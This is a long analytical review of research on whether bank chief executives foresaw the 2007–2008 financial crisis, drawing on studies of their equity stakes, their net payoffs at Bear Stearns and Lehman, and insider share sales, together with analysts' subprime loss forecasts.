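Fahlenbrach and Stulz drew their sample from ExecuComp, a commercial database of executive pay at large listed companies. They removed firms that were not really lenders, such as the stockbroker Charles Schwab, and kept 98, of which 95 had full data on the chief executive's pay and holdings. The 95 ranged from Citigroup down to regional banks with about $2 billion in assets, and their combined assets were $12.3 trillion. All of them made a profit in 2006. By the end of 2008, other companies had bought 12 of them, and another six had left the stock exchange because they went bankrupt or broke its listing rules.

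The median chief executive earned $2.5 million in 2006 and held shares and options worth $35.6 million. For the typical executive, the stake was worth about eight times that year's pay. The average stake was much higher, at $87.5 million, because a few were very large. James Cayne of Bear Stearns had $1,062 million and Richard Fuld of Lehman Brothers had $911.5 million. The next largest stakes belonged to Stan O'Neal of Merrill Lynch with $349 million, Angelo Mozilo of Countrywide with $320.9 million, and Robert Glickman of Corus Bankshares with $281.1 million. A 2009 draft listed Fuld first with $1,003 million, so other accounts quote slightly different sums. Within three years, all five banks had failed or sold themselves to a stronger one.

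The executives could have sold most of their holdings, since about 90 percent of the average stake consisted of ordinary shares and options they already had the right to exercise. Fahlenbrach and Stulz find the options especially telling because many executives waited to exercise them. Someone who expected a crash could have exercised them, sold the shares the same day and kept the profit.

### Larger stakes and worse returns

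The study's main measure of equity exposure is the number of dollars an executive gains when the share price rises 1 percent. An executive with $20 million of stock, for example, gains $200,000. For options, the study calculates the gain using each option's delta, the change in its value when the share price rises by a dollar. The median executive stood to gain $468,000 from a 1 percent rise and to lose about as much from a 1 percent fall.

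They also used three other measures:

- **Percentage ownership** is the share of the bank that the executive owned, counting options by their delta. The median was 1.0 percent, so the executive gained $10 for every $1,000 that shareholders gained.
- **Sensitivity to volatility** is how much the executive's options gain when the share price becomes more erratic. It should pick out people whom options tempted to gamble.
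- **The bonus ratio** is the cash bonus divided by salary. The median was 0.9.

If the crisis happened because bank chief executives had too little to lose, banks whose chief executives had larger stakes should have done better. Fahlenbrach and Stulz tested this with a regression, a method that estimates how one quantity varies with another while holding other factors fixed. They estimated how each bank's share return from July 2007 to December 2008 varied with the measures from the end of 2006, holding fixed the bank's market value, its share return in 2006, and the ratio of its accounting value to its market value.

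The banks with bigger stakes did worse. The coefficient on the dollar gain was −0.062, and one standard deviation of the measure was 1.54:

−0.062 × 1.54 = −0.096

A dollar incentive one standard deviation higher was associated with a return 9.6 percentage points lower. Because the dollar gain is measured as a logarithm, an increase of one standard deviation multiplies it by about 4.7, for example from $468,000 to $2.2 million for a 1 percent rise in the share price. For scale, *Bank CEO Compensation to Enhance Stability* (Takei 2022) calculated an average return of −36 percent over the same 18 months for 62 of these banks.

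Return on equity, which is profit divided by the shareholders' funds in the bank's accounts, gave a similar result. Over the five quarters to September 2008, it was 10.5 percentage points lower for each standard deviation increase in dollar incentive.

The result for share returns is statistically borderline, significant only at the 10% level with 88 banks and all the controls. It was somewhat stronger in a test that excluded the investment banks and controlled for each bank's capital, so Cayne and Fuld do not account for it. The result for return on equity was significant at the usual 5% level, but it seems to come mainly from banks that did not take money from the Troubled Asset Relief Program, the government's rescue fund. At those banks, an incentive one standard deviation stronger was associated with a return on equity about 13 points lower, compared with about 3 points lower at banks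 that took the money. The difference between the two groups could be due to chance. The stakes of the four next-best-paid executives did not predict performance.

Bonuses and options did not predict worse returns either. Banks that paid large cash bonuses relative to salary did worse in a simple comparison, but the link disappeared after controlling for market value and the accounting ratio. Sensitivity to volatility had no significant effect after controls, and the estimate was in the direction of slightly better returns.

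Later studies suggest that the absence of an effect among 95 big banks is weak evidence that options were harmless. Takei studied 721 commercial banks, more than 600 of them too small for the original sample, and found that both bonuses and stock options predicted poor performance and failure. Luo and Song (2012), in *CEO Option Compensation, Risk-taking and the Financial Crisis*, kept the original design but measured the total value of an executive's options instead of their sensitivity to volatility. They found that larger option holdings were associated with more risk, more failures and worse performance.

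### Dollars and percentages

Percentage ownership had a negative coefficient too, but it was not significant for share returns. This is odd, because the two measures are closely related:

dollar gain from a 1 percent rise = 0.01 × fraction owned × market value

In a regression that controls for market value, an executive can have a larger dollar gain only by owning a larger fraction of the bank, so the two measures should give the same answer.

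The two results differ because the regressions also control for different things. The regression on dollar gain holds fixed the number of dollars an executive stood to make from higher volatility. The regression on percentage ownership holds fixed that amount as a percentage of the stake. The first therefore compares executives whose stakes differ in size but who stood to make the same number of dollars from higher volatility, so the larger stake leans more toward plain shares. The second compares larger and smaller stakes with a similar mix of shares and options.

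The two regressions appear to be the same equation written in two ways. In the first, the coefficients on dollar gain and volatility sum to −0.037 (−0.062 + 0.025), close to the reported coefficient of −0.036 on ownership in the second. Both explain 20 percent of the variation in returns.

This makes the 9.6-point figure look less reliable. If an executive's stake is 4.7 times as large and has the same mix of shares and options, the estimated return is 5.5 points lower, with a margin of error from about 15 points lower to 4 points higher. The data don't support the idea that banks did better when their leaders had more to lose, but are only weak evidence that those banks did worse.

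### What could explain the pattern

The study compares different banks at a single point in time, and the chief executives' stakes were not randomly assigned. Boards set pay to suit the bank and the executive, and whatever they were responding to may also have affected the bank's performance. In *Executive Compensation*, Edmans, Gabaix and Jenter (2017) call it "extraordinarily difficult" to identify the effects of pay contracts, and they know of almost no natural experiments that would help.

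Bank size is unlikely to explain much of Fahlenbrach and Stulz's main result, because they controlled for market value. Without that control, large dollar stakes would look harmful if big banks did worse for other reasons, since chief executives of bigger firms tend to have larger dollar stakes. Across large American companies, Edmans and colleagues found that a firm 10 percent bigger has a chief executive with a dollar stake about 5 percent bigger, though a smaller percentage of the company.

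Past success is harder to rule out as an explanation. A rising share price increases the value of the shares an executive already owns. A bank that boomed on mortgages from 2002 to 2006 would have ended the period with a richer chief executive, and its shares would quite possibly have had further to fall. Edmans and colleagues found that the dollar value of executives' stakes rises with share returns in the current year and in each of the four years before, largely for this reason. Controlling for the bank's market value removes much of the problem, because a rising share price increases both the stake and the market value. But Edmans and colleagues found that percentage ownership also rises with past returns, and the only past return Fahlenbrach and Stulz controlled for was the one in 2006.

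There is some evidence that the banks with the highest returns before the crisis lost the most during it. In *Why did some banks perform better during the credit crisis*, Stulz (2012) looked at 164 large banks in 31 countries. One quarter of them returned an average of 39 percent in 2006 and then lost 85 percent in the crisis, while another quarter returned 26 percent and then lost 15 percent.

High risk may also lead to high pay, rather than the reverse. Cheng, Hong and Scheinkman (2015), in *Yesterday's Heroes*, point out that a cautious person will accept a stake in a volatile firm only if the firm pays more overall. Using data on financial firms from 1992 to 2008, they found that firms with a riskier past paid their top managers more than other firms of the same size and type. Bear Stearns, Lehman and Countrywide were among the persistently high payers. Executives who earn more, partly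 in stock, tend to build up larger dollar stakes, so the riskiest banks could have had the richest leaders even if those stakes caused none of the risk.

Lucian Bebchuk, a Harvard law professor, had a different complaint, which was that the test missed its target. He and Stulz debated executive pay on a World Bank blog in early 2012. Bebchuk, in *Lucian Bebchuk’s Response on Executive Pay and the Financial Crisis*, says that critics of bank pay never thought executives owned too little stock. They objected that executives could cash in on short-term results that later reversed. They also objected that pay followed the fortunes of shareholders and ignored bondholders and others who fund a bank. Neither complaint implies that banks with bigger stakes should do better, and the second fits worse performance rather well. This seems right. The study is good evidence against one diagnosis, poor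 shareholder alignment, and it hardly touches the others. (Whether ownership should make anyone careful is a further question. Bhagat and Bolton (2019) found that companies whose directors owned more stock did better, including in 2007–2009.)

The cause of this pattern matters less for the narrower question of what executives believed. The executives with the most money in their own banks were not, on the whole, at the banks that came through the crisis best. If they had known which banks were in danger, they probably would not have left their money there.

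### What they lost

To estimate the losses, Fahlenbrach and Stulz followed the shares that 80 of the chief executives held at the end of 2006, excluding anyone who had left the job before September 2007. They valued shares that an executive sold at the sale price, and the rest at the price at the end of 2008, or earlier if the executive left or the bank disappeared.

| $ million | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile | Mean |
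|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shares held at the end of 2006 | 7.1 | 23.6 | 57.3 | 61.5 |
| Loss on those shares | 0.9 | 5.1 | 20.3 | 31.5 |

The average loss was $31.5 million, about half of the average holding, but only a minority of the chief executives lost vast fortunes. The median loss was $5.1 million, roughly two years of a typical chief executive's pay, which is painful but hardly ruinous. A quarter of the group lost less than $1 million, and one executive gained $13.6 million.

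These figures are too low in one respect, because they exclude anything an executive lost after leaving. The largest loss, $368 million, is almost certainly Cayne's. It equals the loss on an $894 million holding when Bear Stearns's share price fell from $152.48 to $89.65. Cayne stepped down as chief executive in January 2008, two months before the bank's rescue sale, so the total excludes anything he lost after that.

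The figures also exclude options. At the end of 2006, 12 percent of the options that executives had received before 2007 were underwater, meaning that the share price was below the price at which the option let them buy. By the end of 2008, about 70 percent were. An underwater option can become worth using again if the share price rises enough before it expires, but many of these needed a large rise.

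The executives lost an average of $31.5 million, of which $28.8 million was on shares they never sold. According to the paper's text, more than three-quarters of them reported no sales at all. The loss figures imply slightly fewer, since the upper quartile for losses on sold shares is a little above zero.

Executives who sold did so slowly. In a typical quarter of 2007 and 2008, the average executive sold about 2 percent of their original holding, and new stock grants roughly replaced what was sold. But in the quarter when Lehman went bankrupt, by which time the crisis was widely reported, those who traded sold almost 10 percent on average. These figures exclude a common kind of sale, in which an executive exercises options and immediately sells the resulting shares.

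An executive can also keep the shares and get rid of the risk. In a zero-cost collar, for example, the owner gets protection against a fall in exchange for giving up gains above some level. American rules have required insiders to report such deals since 1996. Fahlenbrach and Stulz searched the filings for collars and two similar arrangements and found none. Some insiders may fail to report hedges, but most legal experts consider that illegal, and lawbreaking would have to be widespread to change the overall picture. The filings cover only the company's own stock, so they would not show bets against other banks or against housing.

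### From unsold shares to beliefs

Fahlenbrach and Stulz argue that the executives did not expect a crash, because if they had, they would have sold or hedged their large stakes. They could have sold most of their shares, but they did neither. In *Executive Compensation*, his side of the World Bank debate, Stulz asks why Fuld would voluntarily keep about $950 million in Lehman if he knew he was taking excessive risks.

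The first premise holds up well. The stakes were large compared with pay, and company ownership rules explain only a small part of them.

The claim that a worried executive would have sold is less secure because the law limits insider selling, as Fahlenbrach and Stulz acknowledge in passing. Those limits weaken the claim most for the later part of the period, when executives plausibly knew things the market did not. Early 2007 is more informative. A general worry about house prices was not inside information, so an executive who had that worry could have sped up routine sales with little legal risk, but on average the executives did not.

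The evidence that they neither sold nor hedged is good, apart from the sales that went with option exercises.

If the argument works, it shows only that the typical bank chief executive did not expect their bank's share price to collapse in 2007 or 2008. Luo and Song object that an executive could fail to see a crisis coming and still know that a large loss was possible, and an executive who was knowingly gambling would also have kept the shares.

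Fahlenbrach and Stulz go further and suggest that the executives took risks they thought were good for shareholders but that turned out badly. Stulz adds that a disaster does not prove anyone took too much risk, because very unlikely outcomes sometimes happen. He also notes that banks lost heavily on highly rated securities that nearly everyone considered extremely safe. All of this could be true of an honest executive, but it fits moral hazard just as well, because an executive would profit from moral hazard by holding the bank's shares.

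The claim that the executives did not sell is the step that depends most on the study's design. Fahlenbrach and Stulz counted sales only from the beginning of 2007, more than six months after house prices peaked, so they measured the stakes executives still had after years of opportunities to sell. Fuld sold shares and options worth about $470 million between 2000 and 2006. Stulz regards this as ordinary diversification by a man with too much of his wealth in one company, and points out that it was only about a third of the total. Bebchuk, Cohen and Spamann (2009) dispute the standard story that the crash largely wiped out the wealth of the top executives of Bear Stearns and Lehman.

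The regression cannot identify executives who sold because they were worried, since those who sold heavily did not necessarily have small stakes left. Fuld sold $470 million of shares and still had the second-largest stake of the 95 executives.

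## Cash taken out and shares sold before the crash

Lehman's bankruptcy in 2008 made Richard Fuld's remaining shares worthless. They had been worth $931 million at the share price's peak a year earlier. He still came out about $222 million ahead from 2000 to 2008, not counting his salary. That figure is calculated from data in *The Wages of Failure* (Bebchuk, Cohen and Spamann, 2009), which added up what the top executives of Bear Stearns and Lehman took out of their firms before the collapse.

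### Net payoffs at Bear Stearns and Lehman

An executive's net payoff is everything they took out of the firm over a period, plus the change in value of what they still held. Bebchuk and colleagues estimated net payoffs for the top five executives named in each firm's 2007 report to shareholders. Nearly all of these executives had held senior jobs at their firms since 2000.

| $ million, at January 2009 prices | Bear Stearns | Lehman |
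|---|---|---|
| Cash bonuses, 2000–2008 | 327 | 164 |
| Share sales, minus purchases and the cost of exercising options | 1,106 | 850 |
| Stock left after the collapse | 29 | 0 |
| Total | 1,462 | 1,014 |
| Minus holdings at the start of 2000 | 798 | 601 |
| **Net payoff** | **664** | **413** |

Both executive teams made large net gains, while shareholders who held their stock from 2000 to 2008 lost most of their money. Neither firm's pay rules required executives to return bonuses for profits that were later lost.

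The estimates are probably a little low. Bebchuk and colleagues counted missing pay data as zero, and they valued three Lehman executives' starting stakes at a later date, when the shares were worth more. However, they adjusted for inflation but not for what the executives could have earned by investing their 2000 stakes elsewhere.

At Bear Stearns, almost all of the team's surplus went to the four people below James Cayne, the chief executive. Cayne took out $388 million but had started with $360 million, so he gained only about $28 million in nine years. He sold 2.7 million shares between 2000 and 2007 and still held 5.7 million in 2008. The three others with figures for both dates sold 5.4 million and kept 1.1 million.

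The timing of the sales does not point clearly to foresight either. Fuld's net proceeds rose from $20 million in 2004 to $99 million in 2005 and $109 million in 2006, which might suggest that he saw the crash coming. But Cayne's fell from $67 million in 2003 to $32 million in 2004, $25 million in 2005 and $12 million in 2006. By the same reasoning, this would suggest that Cayne did not see it coming, even though his firm and Fuld's failed within six months of each other.

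### Fourteen large institutions

Two failed firms are a small and unrepresentative sample. Bhagat and Bolton (2010), in *Bank Executive Compensation And Capital Requirements Reform*, looked at the chief executives of 14 institutions at the center of the crisis, including Citigroup, Goldman Sachs, Countrywide and AIG. From 2000 to 2008 these executives sold $3,467 million of their own firms' shares. After subtracting the cost of exercising options and a small amount of buying, they took out $1,771 million, plus $891 million in salaries and bonuses. Their remaining shares lost an estimated $2,013 million in 2008:

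1,771 + 891 − 2,013 = 649

Together, they came out $649 million ahead. They came out ahead at 10 of the 14 firms, and the largest gain was $377 million at Countrywide.

Lehman was the lowest, at minus $311 million. The two studies' figures for Fuld therefore differ by more than half a billion dollars, mainly because they measure his losses from different starting points. Bebchuk and colleagues subtract the $301 million he owned in 2000. Bhagat and Bolton subtract the $796 million his shares lost in 2008, much of which he had gained since 2000. The 2000 holdings are the better baseline for judging whether the nine years from 2000 to 2008 left him richer. Bhagat and Bolton's method ignores any change in an executive's stake between 2000 and the start of 2008, so it overstates Fuld's losses over the whole period and understates those of anyone whose shares had already fallen a long way in 2007.

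The group's result also depends heavily on the starting year. The surplus shrinks to $52 million if the count begins in 2002, and the executives are $412 million behind if it begins in 2004, although they would be slightly ahead without Lehman. Pay accumulates every year and the crash happened once, so a long enough window will put almost any well-paid executive ahead.

Bhagat and Bolton also checked whether selling on this scale was normal. They divided each chief executive's net sales from 2000 to 2008 by the value of their shares in 2000. The median was 60 percent at the 14 giants, 18 percent at 49 lenders that later took government rescue money, and 4 percent at 37 lenders that took none. Bhagat and Bolton call the giants' selling abnormally high, but giant banks may have paid their executives more in stock, which would have given them more to sell.

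### What a positive payoff can show

Bhagat and Bolton explain how selling shares could make a bad gamble attractive. Suppose a trading strategy has six equally likely results each year. Five of them earn $500 million, and the sixth loses $5 billion. The average result, in millions of dollars, is a loss:

(5 × 500 − 5,000) ÷ 6 = −417

Only the executives know this. Investors believe that the worst case is a loss of $1 billion, so to them the strategy looks profitable:

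(5 × 500 − 1,000) ÷ 6 = +250

The share price therefore rises when the bank adopts the strategy. The chief executive collects bonuses and sells shares in the good years, and has a 40 percent chance of five good years in a row. When the disaster comes, the executive loses a fortune on the remaining shares, but may already have taken out more than that.

The chief executive in this example is cynical but doesn't expect a crash in any particular year. A positive net payoff shows that this kind of gamble could have been profitable. It therefore refutes the common post-crisis argument that executives who lost hundreds of millions of dollars couldn't have had a reason to take excessive risks.

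The money Fuld and Cayne took out before the crash does not show that gambling paid better than caution, because nobody can observe what they would have earned from running safer banks. Bebchuk and colleagues acknowledge that the executives would have made much more if their firms had survived.

The executives' net payoff certainly doesn't show that they foresaw the collapse. A sincere optimist with the same pay package who sold some shares every year to spread their risk would have ended up with the same amount. Bebchuk and colleagues say the unsold shares indicate that the executives did not anticipate the collapse, and claim only that the incentive existed and might have mattered.

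Bhagat and Bolton argue that if the losses had been unforeseen, executives and long-term shareholders would both have lost money over the period, so executives' net gains count against that explanation. This doesn't follow, because an executive who was sincerely optimistic would also have gained while shareholders lost. Their draft concluded that pay incentives "led to excessive risk-taking". The abstract of the published version, *Financial crisis and bank executive incentive compensation* (2014), says only that the two are correlated, which is easier to defend.

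### Sales before house prices turned

The timing of executives' share sales is better evidence of what they knew than the total cash they took out. If they sold because they understood their banks' risks, sales should have been heaviest at the banks that later did worst.

Peydró and colleagues tested this with 170 listed American banks, most of them much smaller than Lehman. For each bank, they added up the shares that the top five executives (the chairman, chief executive, finance chief, operations chief and president) sold between January 2005 and March 2006, just before house prices peaked. They expressed the total as a percentage of the bank's market value and subtracted the same figure for 2004. Then they checked whether the increase predicted the bank's annualized share return from July 2007 to December 2008.

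It did. The coefficient was −0.163, and one standard deviation of the increase in sales was 0.45 percent of the bank:

−0.163 × 0.45 = −0.073

Bank stocks returned 7.3 percentage points less during the crisis for each additional standard deviation of increase in executives' share sales. At the median bank, worth about $430 million, one standard deviation was roughly $1.9 million of extra sales. The sales did not predict returns during the rest of 2006, so these executives were not just good at selling when their own share price peaked.

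The 7.3-point figure comes from a regression without controls. When the researchers control for the bank's size, borrowing, past returns and other characteristics, the estimate falls to about 5.9 points but is still statistically significant. By themselves, the sales explain less than 5 percent of the variation in banks' returns. Peydró and colleagues suggest that supervisors could use insider sales as an early warning, but the signal would be very noisy.

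If the sellers had inside knowledge, their sales should predict returns better at banks with more to fear from a housing crash. Among the half of banks that had lent most against real estate, each standard deviation of extra sales went with a return 13.3 percentage points lower, or about 10 points lower after controls. Among the other half, there was no significant relationship. This fits the prediction, but each half had only about 60 banks, and the difference between the two estimates is not statistically significant at the 5 percent level.

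Second, trades by people with less information should predict returns less well. Sales by independent directors did not predict returns, and the estimate is precise enough to rule out an effect as large, per dollar sold, as the one for top executives. Sales by lower-ranking officers did not predict returns either, but the margin of error is roughly four times as wide as for directors, so the test could have missed an effect as large as the one for top executives.

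The study does not show that bank executives as a group rushed to sell before the peak. Peydró and colleagues report that sales rose at 71 percent of the banks, but they compared five quarters with the four quarters of 2004, and they included only banks where a top executive sold shares during the five quarters. The average executive team sold shares equal to 0.29 percent of its bank in the five quarters and 0.25 percent in 2004. That is about 0.06 percent a quarter in both periods, so the average pace of selling did not increase.

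Banks whose executives had sold more shares were no more likely to reduce their borrowing, real estate lending or dividends by the end of 2006. In the abstract of the published version, Peydró and colleagues describe these executives as furthering their own interests without changing their bank's policies. Moral hazard would produce this pattern. But banks find it hard to change course quickly, as Peydró and colleagues acknowledge, and executives who saw no danger would also have left their bank's policies alone.

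### Sales after house prices turned

Cziraki (2011), in *Trading by Bank Insiders before and during the Financial Crisis*, also found that insiders at the most exposed banks sold more, but only after house prices had started to fall. The draft covers insider trades since 1996 at 100 large lenders. Cziraki sorted the banks into three groups by their share returns in the crisis and compared insiders at the worst performers with those at the best.

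In 2004 and 2005, insiders' trades at the worst-hit banks did not differ significantly from those at other banks. In 2006, the percentage of insiders adding to their holdings at the worst-hit banks was about 4 percentage points lower than usual. Insiders there also sold $5 million to $7 million more per bank, an increase of 30 to 40 percent. The change was largest for chief executives, who normally sold about 4 percent of their shares in a year and sold roughly 9 percentage points more in 2006.

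In a second test, Cziraki regrouped the banks by how closely their shares later moved with an index of lower-rated mortgage securities, and looked at sales quarter by quarter to date them more precisely. In the first three quarters of falling house prices, starting in spring 2006, insiders at the most exposed banks sold an extra $1.6 million, $2.7 million and $1.8 million per bank, though bank shares did not fall for another year.

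Cziraki's explanation is that insiders could see house prices falling, as anyone could, but knew better than investors how much their own bank stood to lose. On this account, they sincerely believed in their mortgage investments while prices rose and changed their minds when prices fell.

The published version, *Trading by bank insiders before and during the 2007–2008 financial crisis* (Cziraki 2018), keeps the main result. From mid-2006, insiders at banks with high exposure to housing were 20 percent more likely to sell than insiders at less exposed banks, and the two groups did not differ before 2006. Cziraki also tested a strategy of buying shares in banks whose insiders had sold unusually little in 2006 and betting against banks whose insiders had sold unusually much. The strategy earned a risk-adjusted return of more than 40 percent during the crisis. In the draft, the equivalent returns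 were about 30 percent a year or more, but most were not statistically significant, so the strategy adds little to the evidence from the insiders' trades.

The draft's evidence on who sold is less clear. Fewer executives at the worst-hit banks added to their holdings in 2006, but the dollar value of executives' net sales over the whole year was no different from that at other banks. There was some evidence that independent directors at the worst-hit banks sold more in dollar terms. Dollar totals can mislead because a few people own very large stakes. One Citigroup director, for example, sold $738 million of shares in November 2006, reportedly for estate tax planning. Cziraki capped extreme values so that such trades would not drive the results.

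### Bankers and managers elsewhere

Both of those studies compare banks with one another. *Anticipating the 2007–2008 Financial Crisis* (Adebambo, Brockman and Yan, 2015) tests whether managers of financial firms as a whole were more pessimistic than managers in other industries. It measures executives' and directors' share purchases minus their sales in each half-year from 2006 to 2008, as a fraction of the firm's market value, excluding trades linked to options.

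Managers of financial firms looked more optimistic than managers elsewhere throughout the three years. They were net sellers of their own firms' shares in the first half of 2006, but sold only about a third as much. From the second half of 2007 they were net buyers, while managers elsewhere kept selling. The difference was statistically significant in four of the six half-years. Outsiders were warier of financial firms than of other firms. Stock analysts rated them lower in every month, and large investors such as funds held a smaller fraction of their shares. Adebambo and colleagues conclude that flawed judgment contributed more to the crisis than flawed incentives did.

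The result is good evidence against a widespread sell-off by finance executives. But the average covers many small firms, including insurers and brokers, that had little to do with subprime mortgages. The comparison is also with other managers at the same time, not with finance managers' own earlier behavior, so some of the gap may be permanent.

Insiders' purchases during the crisis are especially hard to interpret. Cziraki found that newly arrived insiders made an unusually large share of the purchases at the worst-hit banks in 2008 and 2009. New executives often have to buy shares to meet ownership rules, so some of this buying may show only that the banks were replacing their managers.

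### Which conflicts disappear

The table lists these studies alongside the one by Fahlenbrach and Stulz, who found that most chief executives kept their shares through 2007 and 2008.

| Study | Firms | Trades compared | Insiders | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peydró and colleagues | 170 listed banks | January 2005 to March 2006, minus 2004 | Top five executives; directors and other officers separately | Sales as a share of the bank's value | Top executives' sales predict worse crisis returns |
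| Cziraki | 100 large lenders | Each year and quarter, before and after mid-2006 | All insiders; chief executives separately | Share of insiders adding to holdings; net dollars sold | More selling at exposed banks from mid-2006, none before |
| Adebambo and colleagues | Listed financial and other firms | Half-years, 2006–2008 | Executives and directors | Net purchases as a share of the firm's value | Finance managers sold less or bought more |
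| Fahlenbrach and Stulz | Large American banks | 2007–2008 | Chief executives | Shares sold and kept | Most did not sell |

Much of the apparent conflict arises because some studies measure the average across the industry and others compare banks within it. Suppose that managers at each of eight sound banks buy $1 million of shares, while managers at each of two banks that later fail sell $3 million. Bankers are then net buyers on average, as Adebambo and colleagues found, but heavy selling still distinguishes the banks that fail, as Peydró and colleagues found.

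Adebambo and colleagues' figures do not rule this out. Finance managers sold most heavily in the second half of 2006, when Cziraki's insiders were also selling. Their lead over managers elsewhere was smallest in that half-year and was not statistically significant.

The findings also differ partly because of the dates studied. Fahlenbrach and Stulz started counting in January 2007. Peydró and colleagues found that sales between July 2006 and June 2007 did not predict crisis returns, even in their own sample, so they see no contradiction. An executive could have sold some shares in 2005 or 2006 and kept the rest through the crash, which makes unsold shares weaker evidence that the crash was a complete surprise. They are still evidence of surprise, because the shares executives kept were worth fortunes.

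### The conflict that remains

Peydró and colleagues found informative sales by insiders before house prices peaked and none in the year or so afterward. Cziraki found the reverse for the same kind of insider at the same kind of bank. If Peydró and colleagues are right, some executives understood the danger while almost everyone else was still optimistic. If Cziraki is right, insiders believed in the boom until it stopped, then reacted faster than the market.

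Peydró and colleagues attribute the difference between their result and Cziraki's to their larger number of banks, choice of insiders and method. The number of banks probably isn't the main reason, because their result also holds for a subset of 44 larger banks from the pay database Cziraki used. The other two explanations are more plausible. Peydró and colleagues looked at the top five executives, while Cziraki's broadest measure combines executives with directors, whose sales before the peak Peydró and colleagues found uninformative. Cziraki also sorted banks into three groups, which discards information about how badly each bank did and could hide a modest relationship. There may therefore have been a difference in 2004 and 2005 that Cziraki's tests did not detect.

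Cziraki's method has an important advantage, though, because it uses a decade of trades for many banks and can compare each bank with its own past. Peydró and colleagues subtract only one earlier year, and they subtract those four quarters from a period of five, so a team that always sold heavily appears to have increased its sales. If habitual heavy sellers tended to work at riskier banks, their sales would predict the crisis even if nobody foresaw it. This could explain some of the result, but probably not all of it, because the typical team's sales were small.

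On balance, the evidence that insiders sold after prices turned is stronger than the evidence that they sold before. Cziraki found that their behavior changed when prices visibly turned. The earlier sales are a real statistical pattern, which Peydró and colleagues checked in many ways, but their cause is harder to tell.

### Ordinary reasons to sell

The need to diversify, which grows when the share price rises, could explain the regular yearly sales at Bear Stearns and Lehman. It explains Cziraki's result less well, because the shares of the worst-hit and best banks had risen at similar rates in 2005 and 2006, and Cziraki controlled for past returns, pay, ownership and the value of unexercised options. It would also not explain why the extra selling started just as house prices began to fall. Peydró and colleagues could control for pay only in their subset of 44 banks, so diversification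 remains a stronger alternative explanation for their result than for Cziraki's.

Option exercises do not account for Peydró and colleagues' result or Cziraki's. Executives sometimes have to exercise options before they expire, so sales linked to exercises can be innocent. These made up 30 to 50 percent of the value of insiders' sales in Cziraki's sample. When Peydró and colleagues excluded option-linked sales, the remaining sales predicted crisis returns more strongly, with the coefficient going from −0.163 to −0.192, while the option-linked sales did not predict returns. Cziraki's count of insiders who added to their holdings is largely unaffected, because exercising an option and selling all the shares leaves a person's holding unchanged.

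The law has the opposite effect, because it deters worried executives from making sales that would otherwise appear in the data. Peydró and colleagues rely on a model in which informed insiders sell early and then stop. This model explains the early sales, the quiet period that followed and the large stakes that executives still had at the end. But it also makes foresight hard to disprove, because executives who sold early look informed, and those who stopped selling or kept most of their shares look careful.

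The model makes one risky prediction, that insiders at the most exposed banks would not have sold unusually heavily between mid-2006 and mid-2007. Cziraki found that they did. They may have been reacting to falling house prices, which were public news, rather than to inside information.

In both studies, the executives sold only a small part of what they owned. In the year house prices began to fall, chief executives of the worst-hit banks sold about 13 percent of their shares. Legal caution may have held them back, but it is hard to believe it would have stopped people who were certain their banks would fail from selling more over a year. Sales of this size look more like the behavior of executives who had come to think their banks were riskier than investors realized but still expected them to survive.

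## Knowing that loans were bad without expecting a crash

Some of the people who packaged mortgages called them garbage in work e-mails, while others in the same business were buying second homes. These facts are consistent because borrowers usually managed to repay even terrible loans while house prices were rising. An insider could know that the loans were bad, and even lie to investors about them, without expecting a national housing crash.

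### Why borrowers could repay bad loans

In an invented example, a household with an unsteady income borrows $190,000 to buy a $200,000 house and runs out of money two years later. If prices have risen 8 percent a year, the house is worth about $233,000, so the household can sell it and repay the lender in full. If prices have fallen 5 percent a year, the house is worth $180,500, and a sale brings in about $170,000 after a 6 percent agent's commission. That leaves the lender about $20,000 short, although the borrower is equally risky in both cases.

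For years, insiders had seen most risky loans turn out well. Foote and colleagues looked at securitized loans to people with credit scores below 620, who typically had a history of serious trouble with debt. More than 80 percent of such loans made from 2000 to 2005 were paid off or not seriously behind after two years. Of the loans made in 2005 with little or no proof of income, only about 10 percent were in serious trouble by 2007. A trader who followed these loans would have correctly learned that bad-looking loans tended to work out, but the evidence came only from a period of rising house prices.

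Gerardi, Lehnert and colleagues (2009), in *Making Sense of the Subprime Crisis*, separate the two things an insider had to get right:

growth in foreclosures = sensitivity of foreclosures to house prices × change in house prices

They conclude that the industry's analysts mostly understood the sensitivity and badly misjudged the change in prices.

### The Lehman scenarios

The best single document for this view is the August 2005 report in which analysts at Lehman Brothers estimated losses on a pool of new subprime loans. Foote and colleagues reproduce its five scenarios:

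| Scenario | House prices | Probability | Predicted loss on the loans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | Rise 11% a year | 15% | 1.4% |
| Modestly aggressive | Rise 8% a year | 15% | 3.2% |
| Base | Growth slows to 5% a year by the end of 2005 | 50% | 5.6% |
| Pessimistic | Flat for three years, then rise 5% a year | 15% | 11.1% |
| Meltdown | Fall 5% a year for three years, then rise 5% a year | 5% | 17.1% |

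Multiplying each loss by its probability gives the expected loss, in percent:

(0.15 × 1.4) + (0.15 × 3.2) + (0.50 × 5.6) + (0.15 × 11.1) + (0.05 × 17.1) = 6.0

Now suppose the analysts had given the meltdown a 30 percent chance and shrunk the other four probabilities in proportion. Those four scenarios contribute 5.155 points to the original total, so the new expected loss is:

(0.70 ÷ 0.95) × 5.155 + (0.30 × 17.1) = 8.9

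The expected loss on the whole pool rises by about half, which is bad but hardly catastrophic. The change matters much more to owners of the lower tranches. According to Foote and colleagues, a 17.1 percent loss would have wiped out all but the highest-rated tranches of most subprime deals. The chance of such a loss rises from 5 percent to 30 percent. The value of a CDO built from lower tranches therefore depended mostly on the probability in the bottom row of the table.

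The Lehman analysts' loss estimates, made two years before the disaster began, proved very accurate. House prices did slightly worse over the next three years than in the meltdown scenario, and by 2012 analysts expected losses of about 22 percent on a comparable group of loans. But the Lehman analysts did not discuss what the meltdown would do to investors, even though their own tables implied widespread defaults and downgrades.

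### What other analysts wrote

Gerardi and colleagues read reports from five large banks, including Lehman, and found much the same combination of good loss estimates and optimism about prices.

In April 2006 analysts at JPMorgan compared house price growth and late loan payments across cities. In Greeley, Colorado, house prices had risen only 6 percent since borrowers took out their loans, and 20 percent of the loans were behind on payments. In Bakersfield, California, prices had risen 88 percent, and only 2 percent of loans were behind. Extending this pattern to a 20 percent fall in prices would have predicted a delinquency rate of 35 percent by May 2008. The actual rate on a similar group of loans was 39 percent.

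The same bank's house price forecasts were much less accurate. In December 2006 a JPMorgan report was titled "More widespread declines with early stabilization signs". By March 2007 the bank had published three more reports announcing stabilization, and its September 2007 report was titled "Near bottom on HPA" (house price appreciation). The November title began with "UGLY!" By May 2008 the analysts expected prices to fall another 15 percent within a year.

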